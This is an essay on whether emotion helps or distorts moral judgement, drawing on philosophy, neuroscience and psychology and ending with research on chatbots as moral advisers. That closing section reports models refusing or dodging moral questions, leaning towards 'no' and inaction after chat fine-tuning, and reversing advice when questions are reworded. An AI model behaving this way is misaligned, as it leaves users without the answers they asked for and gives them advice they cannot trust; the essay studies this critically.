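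Immanuel Kant worried about kind feelings as well. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that when people help others because they enjoy it, their help is right and deserves praise but has no true moral worth, because what they feel like doing matches their duty only by luck. The philosopher Barbara Herman later gave the example of someone who, out of kindness, helps a stranger struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night, and who may therefore be helping a thief.

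In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant wrote that people should seek out sickrooms and debtors' prisons to cultivate sympathy, because it can move them to act when the thought of duty alone might not. He denied only that emotion is a safe guide to what they should do.

The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a similar argument in *Against Empathy* (2016). By empathy he means feeling what one thinks another person is feeling. He compares it to a spotlight, which picks out one person, often someone attractive or familiar, and leaves everyone else in the dark. One of his examples is a 1995 experiment by C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues. Participants heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness, and could move her up a waiting list ahead of other children with a stronger claim. Most of those who had imagined her feelings moved her up, while most of those who had tried to stay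 objective did not.

This is strong evidence for anyone who manages a waiting list. But Bloom wants people to replace empathy with what he calls rational compassion, which means caring about others without sharing their pain. Compassion is also a feeling, so his alternative to empathy still relies on emotion.

### Robots without fear or anger

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin applies the argument to war. He thinks robots could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself. It does not panic or avenge a dead friend, and it need not ignore information that contradicts its expectations.

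Arkin cites a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About a tenth said they had mistreated civilians, and fewer than half agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated someone. Anger may not explain the whole difference, since many of the angriest had probably also seen the most fighting.

The claim is only about obeying the law, and feelings sometimes make soldiers do better than the law requires. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, once had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire, because a man in that state was "visibly a fellow creature". The laws of war allowed him to shoot, and a robot that followed them perfectly could have fired. Arkin could reply that the same laws forbid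 massacres, and that fear and revenge have caused far more deaths than sympathy like Orwell's has prevented.

Even Arkin did not leave emotion completely out of his design. He gave the robot a number called guilt, which rises whenever an attack does more damage than the robot had predicted. As the number passes certain thresholds, the robot loses the use of its weapons, one class at a time. The robot feels nothing, but Arkin evidently thought guilt does something useful in people and that a machine would need a substitute.

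### The case for feeling

David Hume wrote in the *Treatise* that reason is "the slave of the passions". He thought people could use reason to discover facts and work out how to get what they want, but that it could not give them anything to want. Since moral judgements move people to act, he concluded that they cannot come from reason alone. On Hume's view, if a committee member knew everything about Arthur, Beth and Carla but cared about none of them, her knowledge alone would not move her to help them.

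Kantians reply that people can be moved to do something just by seeing that they ought to. Seneca similarly thought that a good man would defend his father out of duty, without getting angry. Hume, however, thought that people mistake calm passions, such as a settled wish for others to do well, for reason, because these passions barely disturb them. If he was right, calm passions may still influence a committee that considers itself dispassionate.

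Hume's friend Adam Smith tried to correct feelings instead of removing them. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he argued that people judge another person's reaction by imagining whether they would react the same way in that person's situation. To avoid favouring themselves, they can ask how an impartial spectator would react. Smith's spectator sympathises with everyone involved, unlike Firth's dispassionate ideal observer.

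Smith knew how narrow untrained sympathy is. If an earthquake swallowed China, he wrote, a humane European would say some sad things and then sleep soundly, though he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet hardly anyone would let millions die to save a finger. Smith thought this was because people can see themselves as the spectator does, as one person among many. He shared Bloom's complaint about sympathy, but his remedy was to extend it to more people. In the hospital, his spectator would feel for Arthur's six years of waiting as well as for Carla's children. The committee would still have to decide which of them the spectator feels for more.

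The British philosopher P. F. Strawson defended feelings that look less respectable than sympathy. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he pointed out that someone who treads on your hand by accident hurts you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you resent only the second person. Resentment and gratitude are reactions to the attitudes other people show towards us. Someone without these feelings would see people as things to manage, cure or avoid. Strawson thought this detached view was sometimes useful, for instance to doctors, but that nobody could keep it up all the time or would have good reason to.

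Resentment can be mistaken. Arthur's would be if he thought a clerk had changed his date out of spite when the clerk had only misread it. But resentment normally fades once a person learns the truth, which suggests that it depends on evidence more than its critics admit.

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, attacked the idea that a good person always consults an impartial principle before acting. Suppose a man can save only one of two drowning people, and one of them is his wife. Williams wrote in 1976 that if the man saves her because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he has "one thought too many", since she might have hoped that the first reason would be enough for him.

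Defenders of principles reply that the husband need not think about them at that moment, as long as he would accept them on reflection. Williams's example is also about a husband, not an official. If a committee member's wife were waiting for the kidney, everyone would want him to stay out of the decision.

### Brain scans and reaction times

Philosophers can only guess how much feeling contributes to ordinary moral judgements. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), Joshua Greene and his colleagues tried to find out by experiment. They suspected that people who would divert the runaway trolley refuse to push a man off the footbridge because the thought of pushing someone is more upsetting.

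In each of two experiments, nine people judged sixty dilemmas in a brain scanner. Some dilemmas were "personal", such as whether to steal one person's organs to give to five others. Some were "impersonal", such as whether to keep the money in a lost wallet, and others had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to take a bus or a train. Several brain areas that earlier studies had linked with emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas. People also took longer to approve of a personal harm than to condemn it, as if they first had to overcome a feeling.

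Greene developed these results into a *dual-process theory*. On this theory, automatic emotional responses typically produce verdicts like "don't push him", and controlled reasoning verdicts like "save the five".

McGuire and three colleagues discredited the evidence from reaction times. They found that several of the personal "dilemmas" gave no good reason to hurt anyone. People rejected these quickly, which lowered the average time for condemning a harm. In the genuine dilemmas, there was no difference in time between condemning a harm and approving of it. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) accepted the correction but defended the theory with later studies. In one, a second mental task slowed people down when they approved of a harm but not when they condemned it.

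That result supports the part of the theory about reasoning more than the part about emotion. A scan cannot show that emotion causes the judgement either, because people might become upset after judging that an act is wrong. Greene and his colleagues stressed in 2001 that their conclusion was "descriptive rather than prescriptive". They tried to explain why people treat the two trolley cases differently, and did not claim to show whether people should.

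### People who have lost some of their feelings

If emotion helps to cause moral verdicts, people who lose some of it should judge differently. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) describes a test of six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. The patients had generally normal intelligence and still knew moral rules, but most had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers compared them with twelve healthy people and twelve patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

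Everyone judged fifty scenarios. The three groups gave similar answers to the impersonal ones, and all six frontal patients rejected personal harms that had no good justification, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the trouble of raising it. The groups differed on thirteen harder scenarios, such as smothering a baby to save several people. The odds that a frontal patient would approve were 4.7 times the odds for a healthy person and 5.4 times the odds for the other patients.

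An odds ratio of 4.7 means that the frontal patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of healthy people, not that they approved 4.7 times as often. If 20% of healthy people approve, their odds are 1 to 4. The patients' odds would then be 4.7 to 4, so about 54% of them would approve. With only six patients, the true figure could be much higher or lower. IEET, a technology think tank, reports that the researchers warned against using these imaginary decisions to predict what anyone would really do.

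The patients were not free of emotion either. In an earlier experiment, people with this kind of damage rejected unfair offers of money unusually often, apparently out of anger. The damage weakened their guilt and compassion and left them short-tempered, which is close to the opposite of what Arkin wants from a robot.

A utilitarian might say that the damage had cured the patients of a prejudice against saving more lives, but another of its effects is harder to see as an improvement. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of research on brain damage, reports that these patients tend to judge acts by their results and overlook intentions. They may think that someone who tries to poison a colleague and fails has done little wrong. Even a utilitarian has good reason to worry about the poisoner, who may try again. The patients'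 neglect of intentions fits Strawson's view that our feelings respond to other people's attitudes.

Damage to the hippocampus, which people need for memory and for imagining scenes, has the reverse effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with this damage approved of sacrificing someone less often than healthy people did. Skin measurements also showed that the patients were more emotionally aroused during the task. The two results make it likely that feeling affects these verdicts, although trouble imagining the scene might also explain the second one.

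### What Damasio inferred

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who later took part in the 2007 study, drew on patients with frontal lobe damage to argue that people who consider a bad option often get an unpleasant bodily feeling. He thought this feeling, which he called a *somatic marker*, makes them drop the option before they have worked out its disadvantages. Greene and Haidt (2002) credit his group's work with arousing widespread interest in how emotion contributes to social judgement.

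One of Damasio's patients drove to the laboratory on icy roads, where other drivers braked in panic and skidded. He calmly followed the correct procedure and arrived safely. The next day Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, and he spent almost half an hour listing the advantages and disadvantages of each. When Damasio finally told him to come on the second date, he said that was fine.

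The same lack of feeling seems to have helped the patient on the ice and hindered him with his diary. On the ice, he already knew the right rule and only had to avoid panicking. With the diary, he had no rule for when to stop comparing options. A program can use a time limit instead of a feeling, but someone has to decide how long it should run and which options it may ignore.

Damasio told Science News that people can judge moral dilemmas by reason alone, by emotion alone or by a mixture of the two.

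### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Psychopaths lack empathy and guilt, and many of them behave very badly. If they cannot tell what is wrong, that would suggest that people need these feelings to recognise what matters morally. If they can tell but do not care, they are evidence for Hume's claim that knowledge alone does not motivate people to act.

One way to test psychopaths' moral judgement is to see whether they can distinguish moral rules from conventions. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three think talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a test of this kind to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths tended not to make the distinction, and treated even breaches of convention as wrong whatever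 anyone in authority said.

Blair had a plausible explanation. According to *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, children normally learn that hitting is bad because they find the victim's distress unpleasant, much like a punishment. A child who isn't bothered by crying would not learn this.

But psychopaths who want to get out of hospital also have a motive to call everything wrong. Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues therefore made participants choose which acts were moral wrongs and which only broke conventions, so that condemning everything would not help. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), they report that total psychopathy scores did not predict how well 109 offenders did on this task, although intelligence and some components of psychopathy did.

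*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of other moral tests, with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated weakly with unusual decisions in dilemmas (0.16) and with unusual moral reasoning (0.10). Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 3% of the differences in people's decisions. These results fit the conclusion, which Marshall and colleagues attribute to Maaike Cima and her co-authors, that psychopaths understand moral principles but do not care about them.

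A defender of emotion could reply that psychopaths may know what is wrong only as a colour-blind person knows that grass is green, from what other people say. Some evidence supports this. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which some participants said what they themselves found acceptable and others said what society would accept. Psychopathy seemed to affect both kinds of answer. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles and so miss how psychopathy affects moral judgement. In its experiments, psychopathy affected how people judged acts that frighten others.

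Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders were more willing than others to excuse accidents that hurt someone. One explanation is that most people, unlike psychopaths, feel the victim's harm even when nobody meant it. The frontal patients made a different mistake by overlooking intentions.

Psychopathy also involves traits other than a lack of feeling, such as poor self-control. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that different parts of psychopathy push moral decisions in opposite directions. Psychopaths are therefore poor models for an emotionless judge, though the mismatch between what they know and what they do supports Hume.

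### Foul smells and moral verdicts

If emotion distorts moral judgement, people should judge more harshly when they feel disgusted for reasons unrelated to the case. In a 2005 experiment, psychologists hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust at the word "take" or "often". The participants judged misdeeds more severely when the description contained their word. Other researchers induced disgust with bitter drinks, filthy desks and a novelty spray that smells of flatulence.

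Landy and Goodwin's *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015) combined fifty such experiments, many of them unpublished. On average, disgust made verdicts harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. This is a small effect: someone of average harshness would become harsher than about 54% of people instead of 50%.

The average effect was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish when they found an effect. After a statistical correction for this, the average was −0.01. So the experiments that seemed to show most directly that feelings distort moral judgement give almost no reason to believe that they do. The result is an equal problem for psychologists who think that feelings produce most of our moral judgements.

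This evidence concerns only disgust unrelated to the case being judged. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found that people who are easily disgusted do condemn more, with a correlation of 0.23 across data from 72,443 people. But this does not show that disgust makes them severe, because, as Landy and Goodwin suggest, severe people may notice more of what disgusts them, such as the mess a neighbour's dog has left.

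Landy and Goodwin also describe a study that used stories in which the only way to prevent a serious harm was to commit incest. People's verdicts depended more on which choice they thought would do less harm than on how disgusted they felt. Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, still calls the debate unresolved. One difficulty is that people who say an injustice disgusts them may be speaking figuratively.

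### One child or a million

Pity seems to distort charity in a similar way. In the best-known comparison in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), people who had just earned five dollars could give some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14.

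The researchers told some participants about the discrepancy, or put them in a calculating frame of mind. These people gave less to Rokia but no more to the statistical victims. Thinking made them more consistent only by making them less generous overall, which is hard to call a better response to hunger and suggests that pity was not the problem.

Later researchers could not reproduce the original effect. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated parts of the study with about a thousand people. Whether participants read about one child or about statistics explained an estimated 0% of the variation in their donations, with an upper bound of 0.3%. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a different single-victim experiment with 2,003 Americans and did not find the effect either.

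The donations in the study by Maier and colleagues were imaginary, and people may feel less pity when no child will get the money. But the researchers also pointed out that participants did not give more when more people needed help. This is also a failure of judgement, and it can happen without pity for anyone in particular.

*Factors impacting effective altruism* (Chan and Feldman, 2025) supports the same conclusion. Chan and Feldman repeated four older studies of charity with 1,403 Americans. Participants favoured their own group and liked to divide their money between several charities even when that was inefficient. Someone can divide money like this without feeling anything for the people it is meant to help.

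### What sacrificial dilemmas can show

Much of the evidence about emotion comes from asking people whether they would sacrifice one person to save several, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people on the track. Psychologists usually call those who say yes utilitarian. But someone might say yes because he cares about all five people, or because pushing the man does not bother him much, so these answers alone don't show that people with fewer feelings are more impartial.

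The philosopher Guy Kahane and his colleagues tested this in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015). They asked whether people who accept such sacrifices also show equal concern for everyone, for instance by giving money to people in poor countries or refusing to favour their compatriots. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, also by Kahane's group, summarises the results as showing either no relation between the two or a negative one. *Sidetracked by trolleys* adds that people become more willing to sacrifice someone when they would benefit themselves, which is not part of utilitarianism.

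Psychologists have since designed better dilemmas. The *CNI model*, the subject of *Beyond Trolleyology*, separates three influences on people's answers: the consequences of acting, moral norms, and a general preference for doing nothing. Each dilemma has four versions, and someone guided by only one of the three would answer as follows:

| Version | Guided by consequences | Guided by norms | Prefers to do nothing |
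|---|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids acting, but acting would do more good | Act | Don't act | Don't act |
| A norm forbids acting, and acting would do more harm | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |
| A norm requires acting, and acting would do more good | Act | Act | Don't act |
| A norm requires acting, but acting would do more harm | Don't act | Act | Don't act |

The footbridge case is the type shown in the top row. Someone who refuses to push may be following a norm or may dislike acting at all, and someone who agrees may care about the result or may not care about the norm. Researchers need the other versions to tell these motives apart. When Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues used the model in 2017, people high in psychopathy responded less to both norms and consequences, so they were not better utilitarians than other people.

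People who give a kidney to a stranger come closer to what utilitarians admire. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* reports that these donors are unusually good at recognising fear in other people's faces. They also tend to have a larger than average right amygdala, a part of the brain involved in responding to fear. People with psychopathy tend to be worse at recognising fear and to have a smaller amygdala. These are correlations, but they make it hard to believe that impartial concern comes from feeling less. The hospital porter who gave Arthur a kidney would probably have done so because he felt something for a man he hardly knew.

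### Which feelings to keep out of which decisions

The evidence is clearest against anger and fear in people who have power over others and little time to think, such as Piso or a frightened soldier. It also counts against close empathy with one person when several people compete for the same thing. In Batson's experiment, the other children on the list lost their places because nobody had imagined how they felt. The hospital's committee could reduce this risk by meeting all three patients or none of them.

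There is much less evidence that guilt, or concern for people who may get hurt, makes moral judgement worse. People who have lost these feelings through brain damage judge hard cases differently and overlook intentions that most people think are important. Psychopaths often know the rules but break them. The evidence also gives no reason to be detached with a spouse or a friend, because people are not supposed to be impartial towards them.

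A formula partly protects the hospital from the feelings it should worry about. The members choose the weights before they know which patients will need a kidney, so pity for Carla cannot sway them. After that, the arithmetic is the same whether the person doing it is calm or furious.

But the weights can reflect what people felt when they chose them. A committee may give points for waiting because its members resent queue-jumpers, and points for youth because they find a young person's death especially sad. They may be right to do so, but the formula then depends on those feelings, even though no one has to feel them again. The public's dread of disability may have influenced Oregon's ranking in the same way, through the telephone survey.

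The hundred-to-one ratio for crack and powder cocaine is a clearer warning. Congress passed the law that created it in October 1986, four months after the basketball star Len Bias died from cocaine. Many people wrongly believed that he had used crack, and the public was frightened and angry. Judges who felt neither fear nor anger were still using the ratio to calculate sentences long after the panic had passed.

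## Language models as moral advisers

Anyone could look up the crack ratio and argue about it, even though Congress may have chosen it in a panic. People with a moral problem increasingly ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, which has no such number for them to inspect. A chatbot runs on a *language model*, an AI system that is trained on text and produces its answers word by word instead of applying a stated formula. It might still be as consistent and impartial as the machine ethicists hoped.

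### Why a chatbot is not a moral formula

Suppose the hospital's committee pastes the three patients' files into a chatbot and asks who should get the kidney. The language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, picks one, usually partly at random, and repeats this until the answer is complete. If the model has a 70% chance of recommending Carla and a 30% chance of recommending Arthur, about three in ten committees asking the same question will get Arthur's name. An engineer can remove most of this noise by making the model always take the likeliest word.

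The effect of wording is harder to remove. The points system uses only years of waiting, tissue markers and age, so nobody can change its verdict by describing Arthur more warmly. A language model uses every word in the file and the order of the names. If a clerk writes "a young mother of 33" instead of "aged 33", the verdict may change, and the committee can't look up how much motherhood counted. The model's output may include an explanation that waiting time mattered most, but this is also generated text and may not describe the calculation that produced the verdict.

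None of this proves that chatbots give bad advice. Many sensible people could not state their principles either, and McDowell thought that nobody could. But the committee has to test a model to establish whether it is consistent, whereas it can check the points system by reading its rule.

### Delphi

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a language model built specifically to make moral judgements. The researchers trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Most of the people who supplied these judgements were educated white Americans doing paid online work.

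Unlike the Andersons, who looked for a principle behind ethicists' answers, the researchers did not want to choose or state any principles. They thought learning from many people's judgements would leave less room for their own moral opinions. They took the idea from Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers could collect people's judgements about many cases and look for patterns in them.

Delphi handles some changes of context well. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. A rule that gave a point to any act done for a child would fail in the last case, so this is the kind of variation Dancy thought principles could not capture.

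On situations outside its training data, Delphi matched the workers' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model that had not been trained on these judgements. This measures how well Delphi predicts what a particular group of people would say, not whether they are right. Jiang and colleagues say they do not necessarily endorse the judgements, and they found that Delphi had pervasive biases and took little account of other cultures. They suggest correcting it with principles of justice, as Rawls later corrected his own method. Somebody would then have to choose those principles, a choice the researchers had tried to avoid.

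*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the Delphi paper, argues that ethics depends on debate, which a model cannot take part in because it has no intentions to communicate. This is a good reason not to treat Delphi as a moral authority. The objection matters less if people use Delphi only to predict what others would find rude or cruel.

### Why the answer is so often "no"

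*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025) is the best-known comparison between chatbots and people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder asked models to say what someone in a realistic dilemma should do, or to answer as that person would.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four studies. In the first, 285 people from a representative American sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) responded to 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or report wrongdoing at work. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought.

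In the problems about the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. In the moral dilemmas, they usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. Psychologists call this preference for inaction *omission bias*.

The second study, with 474 new participants, repeated the dilemmas in logically equivalent wordings. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. For example, a model might say "no" when asked whether you should leave an important call to help your roommate, and "no" again when asked whether you should stay on the call. The third study compared the models with 491 people on everyday problems adapted from the online forum Reddit, and found both biases again.

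404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports the size of the lean towards "no" in the Reddit problems. The average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

These gaps set a minimum for how often the answers are wrong, even if nobody knows which answer is right. Suppose a model supports leaving the call 40% of the time under one wording and 70% under the other. If leaving is right, the model is wrong 60% of the time under the first wording and 30% under the second, an average of 45%. If leaving is wrong, the average is 55%. Any 30-point gap means an average error of at least 15%, half the gap. The error is that low only if leaving is right and support is 100% and 70%, or leaving is wrong and support is 30% and zero. By this reasoning, at least 17% of the answers from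 the worst of the four models were wrong, compared with at least 2.3% for people, and the true figures could be much higher.

Someone can consistently believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so the lean towards inaction is not an error in the same way. But the models' answers do not fit that belief very well. 404 Media reports that in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant taking action. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people. Much of their apparent altruism was therefore a preference for leaving things as they are.

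In the fourth study, the researchers looked for the cause of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The first had only been trained to predict text. The second had also been *fine-tuned*, or trained further, to work as a chatbot, which often involves using people's ratings of a model's answers. The third, Centaur, had been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases, so fine-tuning for conversation is a more likely cause than the original training text or fine-tuning in general. Cheung and colleagues say only that the biases likely arise this way, and their evidence comes from a single family of models.

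The explanation is plausible because someone who rates one answer at a time can't see that two answers contradict each other. They may rightly give a high rating both to a careful "no" about leaving the call and to a careful "no" about staying.

Models do not favour inaction in every test. According to *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, published in January 2026, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet often judged inaction immoral. The researchers used different dilemmas and asked their questions through ordinary chat websites, so whether a model favours inaction may depend on the dilemmas chosen as well as on the model.

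### Changing the question

Small, morally irrelevant changes in presentation can affect a model's verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers changed when they relabelled two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views could not be upheld.

A language model's refusal to answer can also be mistaken for a moral view. An earlier study found that a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem before answering, was more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save five. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the study with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two newer reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini. When he named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered "yes" only 14% of the time,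 but 69% of its responses were refusals or gave no clear answer. When he described the situation in full, it answered "yes" every time.

GPT-4o-mini also said "yes" 99% of the time when Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. That is weaker evidence of inconsistency, because an act can be permissible without being what you should do. The same distinction might explain why the model called pushing the man off the footbridge permissible in 92% of its answers but hardly ever said that the user should do it. But in the lever case it kept saying "yes" even after Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so it is risky to assume that the model was drawing this distinction.

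The two reasoning models' answers about the lever were more consistent, with between 86% and 100% "yes" under every wording. Their answers about the footbridge varied more. o3-mini, which had refused most of the shorter requests, went from 2% to 71% "yes" when Himmelreich described the case instead of naming it.

Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o's answer to his original question about the lever was "yes" 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later. No user could have predicted this change, and the company listed the same version of the model on both days. The hospital's points system, by contrast, changes only if somebody edits it.

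Irrelevant text can also change a model's moral answers. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, unrelated stories, such as one about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before moral questions. After unpleasant stories, a small Llama model became over 30% less likely, on average, to choose the right action in clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. GPT-4.1, the largest of the four models they tested, often showed no significant change.

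The experiment drew on studies in which smells and noises seemed to affect people's behaviour. The experiments on disgust suggest that such effects on people's moral verdicts may be close to zero. A program that cannot smell may therefore react more to the description of a smell than people do to the smell itself. Text about emotions affected the small models even though they have no emotions.

### Newer models

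The four chatbots that Cheung and colleagues compared with people are now old. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten later models on twenty dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, and Gemini 3 Flash. The study does not cover models released since September 2026.

A model that often answers "no" may be biased towards that word, towards the second option, or towards rejecting what the question proposes. Huang separated these biases by asking whether the model approved of an action or opposed it, by changing the order of the options, and by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

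Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap when it answered without reasoning first. With "yes" printed before "no", its support for an action was on average 91 points lower when it had to say "yes" to express it than when it had to say "no". The word "no" accounted for 70 of these points and its position for 21:

- "Yes" printed first: 70 + 21 = 91
- "No" printed first: 70 − 21 = 49

The reasoning about minimum errors implies that at least 45% of the answers with "yes" first were wrong, so they were at best slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

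GPT-5.6-Luna's gap on the same test was only 8 points, small enough to be chance. But when the options had neutral labels, it leaned by 42 points towards affirming the position named in the question, whether that was approval or opposition. A test that only reversed yes-or-no questions would have missed this.

Reasoning before answering helped different models in different ways. It reduced Sonnet 4.5's gap by 70 points and GPT-5.6-Luna's lean towards affirming from 42 to 22. Opus 5's biases were all small at its highest reasoning setting. Newer models were not always better than older ones.

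Huang also found that models' opinions were more stable than their yes-or-no answers. Their numerical ratings of actions stayed fairly similar across different scales and wordings. When models stated a decision in their own words, a second model could classify almost all of the answers, and these classifications agreed well with the ratings. The committee would therefore learn more by asking a chatbot to rate each patient, or to discuss the choice freely, than by asking "Should Carla get the kidney?"

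This is the best evidence that a language model can be fairly consistent without a stated formula. But Huang changed only the form of the question, not the story, so the study does not show whether rewriting Arthur's file would change his rating. Huang also did not test the lean towards inaction.

### Whether the advice is impartial

Consistent advice can still favour one group. Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models four kinds of dilemma about people who differed in characteristics that discrimination law typically covers, such as race and sex. Over 50,400 trials, every model showed significant biases, though these sometimes differed between models. Models that anyone can download and run showed stronger preferences for marginalised groups than the others did.

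Some people might defend such a preference as a way to make up for past disadvantage, but it is not the impartiality that Gips and the Andersons hoped for. It is also harder to correct than the race term in the kidney equation.

Models are also more accurate about some people's values than others'. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* describes 2026 research in which models misjudged the moral values of people outside the West. Most of the text that models learn from comes from Western societies. Zhijing Jin and her colleagues gave 19 models trolley dilemmas in more than a hundred languages, and reported in 2025 that the answers matched human preferences considerably better in some languages than in others. Two relatives of the same patient could get different advice from the same chatbot if they asked in different languages.

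### What the advice does to people

In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and her colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers who found the lean towards "no", told Dolan that the ratings don't mean the chatbot's advice is sounder. Readers who see one well-written answer can't tell whether the chatbot would have defended the opposite course just as well.

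Soon after ChatGPT's release, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked it several times whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. In their 2023 study, 767 Americans each read one of these answers and then judged a trolley or footbridge case. They tended to follow the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

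The version of ChatGPT in that study is long out of date, but the finding about people may still hold. If users don't notice that advice has influenced them, telling them it came from a machine will not protect them.

People say they are wary of machine advisers, though. In four studies with 2,604 participants, Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) found that people trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones. They especially distrusted advisers, human or machine, who gave utilitarian advice, and they expected machines to be utilitarian. Even those who agreed with a machine's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than they would with a human adviser. A company that wants people to trust its chatbot therefore has a reason to train it away from utilitarian answers, whether or not those answers are right.

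In an experiment reported in *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), participants preferred language models' answers to human ones in moral scenarios, but were less likely to agree with an answer if they believed a machine had written it. People seem to dislike the idea of a machine adviser more than its advice.

### Deferring to a machine

Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability* imagines a future in which people willingly put AI moral advisers in charge instead of using their own judgement. Even if the advice were excellent, some philosophers would think these people had lost something.

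The British philosopher Alison Hills gave the example of Eleanor, who wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat, asks a reliable friend instead of thinking about it, and believes the answer. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. Hills thought that moral understanding includes being able to explain a judgement and apply the same reasons to a new case. Without her friend, Eleanor would not know what to think about leather shoes. Similarly, a committee that followed a chatbot's advice to choose Carla might not know what to do if her operation had to be postponed.

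The usual reply is that people already defer to wise friends. The philosopher David Enoch defended such deference with the example of someone who tends to support his country's wars at first and regret it later. His friend usually sees from the start that the wars are unjustified. Enoch argued that when the next war comes, he should follow his friend's judgement, because insisting on his own would put other people at greater risk for the sake of his moral independence.

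Enoch's argument is persuasive when other people would suffer from a mistake, as Arthur and Carla would. But it requires reason to think the adviser is more reliable than oneself. The man has seen his friend judge several wars correctly. A chatbot has talked to millions of people, but a user sees few of those conversations and rarely finds out whether the advice was good. If the chatbot's answer changes when the user reverses the question, that is direct evidence against relying on it.

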